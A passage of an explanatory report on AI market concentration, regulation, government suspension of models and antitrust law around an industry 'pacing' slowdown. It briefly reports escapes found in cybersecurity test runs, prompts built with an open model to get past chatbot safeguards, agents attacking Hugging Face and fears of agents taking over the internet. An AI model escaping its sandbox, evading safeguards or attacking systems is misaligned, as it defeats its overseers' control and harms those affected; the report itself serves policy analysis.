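| Smallest fine that deters | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| That fine as a share of annual revenue | 4% | 40% |

The smallest fine that would deter cheating is the same in both markets, because each of the four companies is ten times as likely to get caught but also gains ten times as much from cheating. Concentration helps only because a large company can pay the fine. A regulator could realistically collect 4% of a company's revenue, but a fine of 40% might bankrupt the company.

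The result is different if the gain doesn't depend on size. If every company would save $50 million by skipping the tests, a fine of $100 million is enough to deter the four companies, but deterring the forty still takes a fine of $1 billion. Real gains are probably a mixture, because the cost of testing a model is roughly fixed, while the sales a company loses by waiting for the results grow with its size.

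The 50% chance of finding a violation may be too optimistic for a large company. When Anthropic reviewed its 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, it found three escapes. An inspector who checked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Inspectors would need automated searches or tips from employees. A company ten times as large may also cost more to inspect.

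### Rules that already apply to few companies

California and New York wrote their AI safety laws so that the strictest duties fall on a few large developers. The EU instead singles out the most capable models.

| Law | Whom the main safety duties cover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before | $1 million per violation |
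| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, from January 1, 2027 | The same two thresholds | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes above $10^{25}$ training operations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Developers can show that they comply with the EU law by following a voluntary code of practice. Only the code's safety chapter is specific to the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the original signatories in the summer of 2025. xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the original list included none of the major Chinese developers. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law, but has to show in another way that it does.

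These thresholds show that regulation doesn't require a concentrated market. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April, and most of them are probably too small for California's strictest duties. An inspector's workload depends on how many companies build the most dangerous models, not on how they divide the sales. Four companies with equal shares have an HHI of 2,500. If one of them grew to 85% and the others shrank to 5% each, the index would rise to 7,300, but there would still be four companies to inspect.

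Size is an imperfect guide to danger, though. A research company with a powerful unreleased model and no sales would avoid California's heavier duties. A threshold based on the number of operations used in training also misses more models as developers learn to train them with fewer operations.

The American fines are far too small to deter a large company by themselves. If a company has a 50% chance of getting caught, a $1 million fine outweighs a gain of up to $500,000. Releasing a major model two weeks late could cost OpenAI $50 million to $130 million in profit, by the earlier estimate. The state laws therefore depend mostly on publicity, lawsuits and the companies' own wish to comply.

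The EU's maximum fine is more serious. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $40 billion at an annual rate, so a fine of 3% would be $1.2 billion. With a 50% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is $600 million, well above the cost of the delay, but with a 5% chance it is only $60 million, which might not be enough to deter the company.

### Who has a reason to lobby?

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries often obtain the regulation they want, an outcome economists call regulatory capture. Stigler found, for instance, that in the early 1930s US states where farms used more trucks tended to allow heavier ones.

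Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a small group of companies might be better at lobbying against a safety rule. Suppose weakening the rule would save an industry $100 million a year and the lobbying campaign would cost $5 million. In an industry of four equal companies, each would save $25 million, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. In an industry of forty, each would save $2.5 million, which is less than the campaign costs, so each would prefer that somebody else paid.

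Regulatory capture can make rules too strict as well as too weak. Vipra and Korinek warn that large developers may ask for safety standards or limits on computing power that smaller competitors can't afford to meet. They also expect more lobbying as AI spreads through the economy, because the companies will have more money at stake. But if AI companies want different rules, they may spend much of their lobbying money opposing each other.

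A regulator also has fewer answers to compare when there are few companies. If a developer says a safety test takes three months, the regulator can ask how long others need. Suppose honest answers typically differ from the true average by 20%. The average answer from 39 other companies would typically be off by about 3%, compared with about 12% for three. Three companies could also coordinate their answers much more easily than 39 could.

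### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill is a rare test of the capture argument because it shows what a leading developer asked for when it didn't expect the public to see the text.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would require independent evaluators to assess developers and their models. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

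The department could then ask a federal court to block the model, but only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of the House introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes the main differences:

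- **Evaluators:** FRONTIER sets licensing requirements, while Anthropic's draft lets evaluators certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.
- **Blocking a model:** Under the draft, the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public, but the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model on sale.
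- **State laws:** Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

The draft wouldn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or models either, so Congress would have to pass another law each time the rules needed tightening.

Bullock's worry about evaluators has some evidence behind it, since garages in New York and Chile passed more cars when they had more competitors.

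An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, gave the fullest reply, which Mowshowitz reprints with objections in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino wrote that Anthropic had turned its published policy framework into legislative language because congressional offices asked what it would look like, and that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted.

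Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state laws so states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended court review as a guard against abuse of the blocking power, but agreed that the standard of proof shouldn't be so high that nobody uses the power. The damage thresholds came from California law, and he was open to changing them.

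Mowshowitz objects that Cimino compares AI with workplace and chemical hazards, where the damage from a mistake is usually limited. A frontier model could do permanent damage, so he thinks the government should take it down first and argue afterwards. He also notes that the evaluator the developer chose might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

The draft gives the capture argument some support, because it would have made Anthropic harder to regulate. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that the company had told Congress in June to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. But the draft doesn't look like an attempt to keep competitors out, since cheap audits would help small developers too. Hashim also considers its provisions on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research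 better than FRONTIER's.

Federal officials had acted against Anthropic twice that year, which gave it another reason to want limits on the government's power. Regulatory capture also requires getting the law passed, and public criticism led Anthropic to promise changes within days. One of forty competing companies might have asked for the same terms, but congressional offices would probably have paid it less attention.

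### Would a government suspend a popular model?

A regulator's threat to suspend a model works only if the developer believes it. The threat becomes less believable as more people depend on the model, because suspending it would do more damage.

Suppose 50,000 businesses rely on an AI model, and each loses $2,000 for every day it has no model to use. An 18-day suspension costs them $1.8 billion if they have no alternative, but $300 million if they can all move to another supplier in three days. A regulator who expects the suspension to prevent $1 billion of harm would go ahead only if the businesses could switch.

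Being able to switch providers easily therefore helps regulators as well as customers. Replit moved its products from Anthropic to OpenAI in a few days, and at least about 64% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp also pay OpenAI. But it would be far harder for all of Anthropic's customers to switch at once. Anthropic receives 55% of businesses' API spending and OpenAI 31%, so OpenAI's API sales would have to nearly triple to replace everything Anthropic sells, and it might not have the chips to do that.

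The US government forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its AI models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that officials had barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that day to be sure it complied.

The company believed the order concerned a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the technique exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It objected to recalling a product used by "hundreds of millions" of people over such flaws, but repeated its support for a blocking power with clear legal rules. According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the warning came from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's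 main cloud provider. Fable returned on June 30, and Mythos returned only for US organizations that the government had approved.

The order shows that a government can stop one of the largest developers within hours, but the two models were only days old and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could go back to what they had used the week before. Suspending a model that thousands of companies had used for a year would be much harder. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a developer could cite its customers' dependence in court, because the judge would have to consider the harm to users.

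A government can avoid much of this problem by acting before release, when a model has no customers to disrupt. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request. An executive order signed that month had set up a framework for checking the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but participation was voluntary and officials were still working out the details. A regulator can also choose a smaller penalty, such as stopping new sign-ups, without disrupting existing customers.

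### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Customers can also pressure AI companies, and the largest customers don't always ask for more safety. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) began because the company wanted to limit how the military used its models.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the history from the court's opinion. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its terms for national security work, but still banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused on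 February 26.

On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its removal as soon as practical and within 180 days. The designation also keeps defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The government relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. The results have been mixed:

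- **August 2026:** A federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.
- **September 25:** The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the contract allowed.
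- **October 13:** Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarizes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary almost unlimited power over contractors, even without evidence of bad intent.

On November 20 the request still seemed to be pending. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that had favored the executive branch.

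Each side had leverage because it had alternatives. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had many other customers. By the third quarter it was taking in about $185 million a day, so the contract was worth roughly one day of sales. Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation. The Pentagon could remove Claude because other companies sell capable models, although it allowed itself up to six months to do so. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to insist on its terms.

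A government with power over a developer will therefore not necessarily use it to improve safety. In this case, the government punished a company for keeping restrictions that the company considered necessary. Supporters of the Pentagon's position can reply that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how the military uses a lawful product. But other developers have now seen that the government can punish a supplier for insisting on limits, and some may decide not to ask for any.

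### What banks suggest about concentration

Vipra and Korinek conclude that both extremes are risky. They think a single responsible developer would be better than a reckless race. But a few companies earning monopoly profits could also afford to build more powerful models sooner and use their buying power to get chips and researchers. If many industries relied on one of those models, a single flaw in it could affect them all.

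They recommend keeping the market open to new competitors while regulating the leading developers much like public utilities, with required standards for safety and reliability. Their 2023 paper is theoretical, so it can't show which effect is larger.

Banking offers some data on a similar question. *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises* (2006), by Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine, studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that those with more concentrated banking systems were less likely to have a banking crisis. The study measured concentration by the three largest banks' share of bank assets, and controlled for economic conditions, regulation and national institutions.

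The study also found that crises were more likely in countries whose rules and institutions restricted competition, for instance by making it hard to open a new bank. Beck and colleagues concluded that concentration is different from weak competition, so the two results don't contradict each other. A country can have three very large banks that compete hard and face a constant threat of new entrants, or many small banks that the law protects from competition.

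This fits Vipra and Korinek's advice to accept a few large developers while keeping the market open, but it is weak evidence about AI. The sample ends a decade before the 2008 financial crisis, when the failure of large banks did enormous damage. In follow-up work, the same economists suggested that concentrated systems may be safer because large banks spread their loans more widely. AI developers have no obvious equivalent, since a flaw in one model can affect all its users at once.

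### Open-weight models

Everything above assumes that a company can still change or withdraw its model. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, even if a regulator fines the developer. They can also leave out the safety filters and retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

People can also use published models to bypass the safeguards on closed ones. Vipra and Korinek describe how researchers used Meta's open Llama model in 2023 to devise prompts that got past the safety restrictions on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

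A regulator could require the companies that host open-weight models to run filters, but enforcing this would be much more like regulating forty companies than four. Suppose there are 400 hosts, and each saves $100,000 a year by leaving the filter out. If the regulator inspects four hosts a year and has a 50% chance of finding a violation, each host has a 0.5% chance of getting caught. The fine would have to be $20 million to offset the savings, which many small hosts couldn't pay. Inspecting the largest hosts first would cover a lot of commercial traffic, but would miss those who run the models themselves, whether companies like Airbnb or criminals.

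Open-weight models handle about 19% of the tokens that American businesses use, and Epoch AI estimates that the best ones trail the best closed models by about four months. If that estimate holds, a strict standard that covers only closed models would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about four months. That delay is still useful, because software companies can use a closed model to find and fix security flaws before attackers have anything as good.

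The best time to regulate an open-weight model is before its release, while the developer can still add safeguards or decide not to publish. The laws in California and the EU can apply to open-weight developers at that stage. But Chinese developers receive 89% of American businesses' spending on these models, and an American or European regulator may have little power over a company with few staff or assets in its territory. The regulator could still set conditions for domestic companies that host the model.

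## Can AI companies lawfully agree to slow down together?

AI companies can lawfully share safety tests, and they can jointly ask the government for a law that slows them all down. A private agreement to slow down would be legally risky in the United States even if every company's motive were safety, because the Supreme Court has rejected safety as a justification for restricting competition.

### The pacing proposal

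The head of Anthropic proposed slowing down together on September 12, 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
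2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The second step raises antitrust problems because competitors would be limiting themselves together. Amodei acknowledged this and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

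His main rivals responded the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed in a post on the need to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

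On September 18, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking for an injunction and three times their losses. No ruling had been reported by early December.

### The request for an exemption

The companies found little support in Washington. President Trump called the idea behind the proposal a "sick conspiracy". Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from the antitrust laws. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

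Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a "broad" exemption that would let them slow down together. The request goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. The administration called it "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect the companies from competitors. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

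Congress had been considering something smaller than an exemption for a joint slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would cover sharing information about threats. An exemption like that would let OpenAI warn Anthropic about an attack, but not let the two agree to delay their next models. No exemption for a joint slowdown had been reported by early December.

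The White House instead signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

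By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pace frontier development more generally (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. It had also delayed some training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A law would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same speed limit don't need an agreement with each other.

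### Why four companies can cooperate more easily than ten

Economists use a simple model to explain when competitors can keep an agreement that no court will enforce. Suppose $n$ equal companies sell the same product year after year. If they all keep the price high, they split a yearly profit of $\pi$ equally. If one undercuts the rest, it takes all of $\pi$ for one year. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again.

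Let $\delta$ be how much a company values a dollar of next year's profit compared with a dollar today. Keeping the agreement is worth

$$\frac{\pi}{n}\left(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots\right)=\frac{\pi}{n(1-\delta)}$$

and breaking it is worth $\pi$. Each company therefore keeps the agreement if

$$\delta \ge \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Four companies can cooperate if each values a dollar earned next year at 75 cents or more today. With ten companies, the threshold is 90 cents, because each company gets a smaller share from cooperating and has more to gain by cheating.

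A "year" in this model represents the time it takes the other companies to detect a breach and respond. Suppose AI companies value profits a year away at half of today's because the industry changes so fast. Four companies could still cooperate if they detected and responded to a breach within about five months, but ten would need to do so within about eight weeks.

A company would break an agreement to slow down by training or releasing a better model earlier than agreed. Such an agreement would be easier to keep among four companies than among ten, but so would an agreement to fix prices. The small number of frontier developers therefore makes a safety agreement more practical, but it also gives competition authorities more reason to distrust one.

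### Decisive leads and secret training runs

The result assumes that a company that cheats gains one year's profit and is then punished. In a race to build very powerful AI, a company that cheats might get so far ahead that the others could no longer punish it.

Suppose four companies each earn $10 billion a year under an agreement and value next year's dollar at 90 cents. Keeping the agreement is worth $100 billion to each, and breaking it is worth $40 billion, so it holds. Now suppose that breaking it also brings a 10% chance of a decisive lead worth $1 trillion. Breaking it is then worth $140 billion, and the agreement collapses. This can happen if even one company believes the lead is worth that much, whether or not it is right.

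Secrecy also weakens the agreement. If the others have only a chance $d$ of noticing a breach each year, and the cheat keeps taking the whole profit until they do, the condition becomes

$$\delta \ge \frac{n-1}{n-1+d}$$

| Chance of noticing a breach each year | Lowest $\delta$ for 4 companies | Lowest $\delta$ for 10 companies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 0.92 | 0.97 |

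Four companies with a 25% chance of detecting cheating find it harder to cooperate than ten companies that always detect it. Customers see a price cut at once, but a company can train a model for months without outsiders knowing.

Counting chips would be the obvious way to check compliance, but it might miss a lot. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. A company could therefore respect a limit on computing and still improve its models quickly. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limiting it would have some effect.

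A more reliable check would measure models' abilities directly, including those of unreleased models. That requires access to the company's internal systems, which Amodei's embedded evaluators are supposed to have. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the bank supervisors Amodei compares them to work only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators could still make a breach more visible, which raises $d$, but the other companies would then have to respond by speeding up themselves, which is a strange way to enforce a safety agreement.

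An agreement among American companies also wouldn't bind Chinese developers. If the closed models stopped improving for longer than their lead of about four months, open-weight models would probably catch up. This limits how much a private pause could improve safety and how much the companies could charge during it.

### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it.

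An agreement to improve products more slowly doesn't clearly belong to either group, but it has a close precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution-control devices. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as research cooperation. They settled without admitting guilt and promised not to restrain each other's work on such devices. Because the case settled, no court ruled on how to judge the agreement.

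A safety motive is unlikely to make an agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client before the client chose an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, badly designed buildings and bridges that could kill people. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It ruled that the Act assumes competition is good for the public, and it didn't examine whether the association was right about safety.

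AI companies could try to distinguish their case by pointing out that the engineers banned a form of price competition outright, whereas an AI agreement might delay only models that fail a safety test. They could also argue that a safer model is a better product, a benefit to competition that courts do consider. But if they argued that competition itself makes AI companies careless, they would be making almost the same argument as the engineers.

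The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether AI safety agreements needed special treatment. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance from the competition agencies. One warned that *Professional Engineers* may stop courts from weighing safety against harm to competition. Another said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

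### What the companies may do together

AI companies can develop shared tests and technical standards, as long as the process is fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring had recruited 230 people to pack a meeting of a fire-safety association, where they voted against allowing plastic pipes in its model code. The Supreme Court held that the company could be liable, even though governments routinely adopted the code as law. If four AI companies wrote a safety standard that only closed models could meet, a developer of open-weight models might bring a similar claim.

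Competitors may also jointly lobby the government for a law, even if they intend it to hurt rivals, under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore campaign together for a mandatory slowdown, but the ruling doesn't protect an agreement to start slowing down before the law passes.

AI companies that aren't sure whether a plan is legal can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Private plaintiffs can still sue in either case. A 1984 law also lets companies register joint research projects with the government, which limits damages over those projects to actual losses instead of three times that amount.

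### European law leaves more room

*AI & Antitrust* (2021), by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, examines cooperation between AI developers mainly under EU law. One of its examples is OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project came close to building human-level AI first. Hua and Belfield see real legal risks in such plans but think careful design can reduce them.

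EU law bans agreements that restrict competition unless they meet four conditions. They must improve products or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place.

In 1999 the European Commission allowed an agreement among washing machine manufacturers to stop making their least efficient models. It estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the better machines. But in 2021 it fined two German carmakers a total of €875 million for agreeing with a third to limit the size of their exhaust-fluid tanks, which left their cars more polluting than they could have been. The third carmaker avoided a fine because it had reported the agreement.

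An AI pause could resemble the washing-machine agreement if the companies stopped selling models that failed a safety test but kept selling the rest. But they would have to show that their customers benefited, and much of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe would go to people who aren't customers.

### The plaintiffs and the companies

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, lobby for regulation or ask for an exemption, and they don't claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. But they say the law forbids the "shortcut" of agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They argue that subscribers will get less for their money if the models improve more slowly.

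Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports instead of leaked emails. They present Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. That last argument is harsh, since a careful company would also request a waiver before acting.

The companies hadn't publicly answered the lawsuit when Huamani reported on it, but their earlier statements suggest part of their case. Amodei wrote that pacing means only taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training. In July, employees of several AI labs had signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. If that pressure is as strong as they say, the plaintiffs' demand that each company slow down alone won't help much.

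The companies' best defense may be that they never agreed to slow down. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff has to allege facts that point to an agreement, not just to companies behaving alike. Musk's three words aren't much of a commitment. Altman's specific promise was to admit evaluators, which doesn't limit what OpenAI sells. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept cutting prices, with cuts ten days after the essay and again in November.

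Lehane's statement is more dangerous for the companies because it refers to weeks of private work between competitors. Those talks were probably lawful if they covered tests and evaluators, but the plaintiffs have a much stronger case if the companies discussed how long to delay their next models.

### Telling a safety pause from a way to end a price war

Companies sometimes use public statements to end a price war. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed newspaper advertising inserts, told investors on a conference call that the company would raise prices if its only major competitor did too. The FTC treated this as an illegal invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. Amodei did not mention raising prices in his essay, but a slowdown could make AI companies richer even if none of them discussed prices.

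The invented company from earlier loses $3 per million tokens once training is counted, because it replaces its model every year. If it and its competitors all agreed to keep their models for two years, it would make a profit of 50 cents per million tokens without changing its price. At least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to work other than serving customers. Cutting that by a quarter would save about $1.5 billion every six months.

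So the companies have a financial motive whether or not their fears are sincere. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, interprets the proposed slowdown as commercially motivated. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. But Amodei also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is some evidence against the commercial interpretation, because a company looking only for legal protection would probably want less liability.

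Motives are hard to prove either way, so the terms of an agreement are better evidence.

| Term | Safety pause | Way to end a price war |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training or release of models above a set level of danger | Prices, discounts, usage allowances or ordinary upgrades |
| When it ends | When a model passes agreed tests, or on a fixed date | When the companies choose |
| Who checks it | Evaluators or officials, who report only whether a company complied | The companies, by exchanging their plans |
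| What competitors learn | Accidents, security threats and test methods | Launch dates, prices and chip purchases |
| Newcomers | Can sell any model that passes the same tests | Face rules that protect the existing companies |

Prices would help too, but investigators would need to look at small models like GPT-6 Luna rather than the most advanced ones. Margins on the most advanced models could rise even during a sincere pause, because a model that stays on sale longer gets cheaper to serve. Small models have been central to the price war, and most would probably be far below any sensible danger threshold. If their prices stopped falling when the pause began, while independent hosts kept cutting prices for open-weight models of similar quality, the companies would need to explain why.

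The companies could also agree to spend the money they save on safety work and let auditors confirm the spending. A company that wanted only higher profits would have no reason to accept that term.

These terms would help the companies get a favorable letter from the Justice Department, and they would matter a great deal in Europe. They might not be enough in an American court, because the government won its 1978 case against the engineers without having to prove that their concern for safety was insincere.
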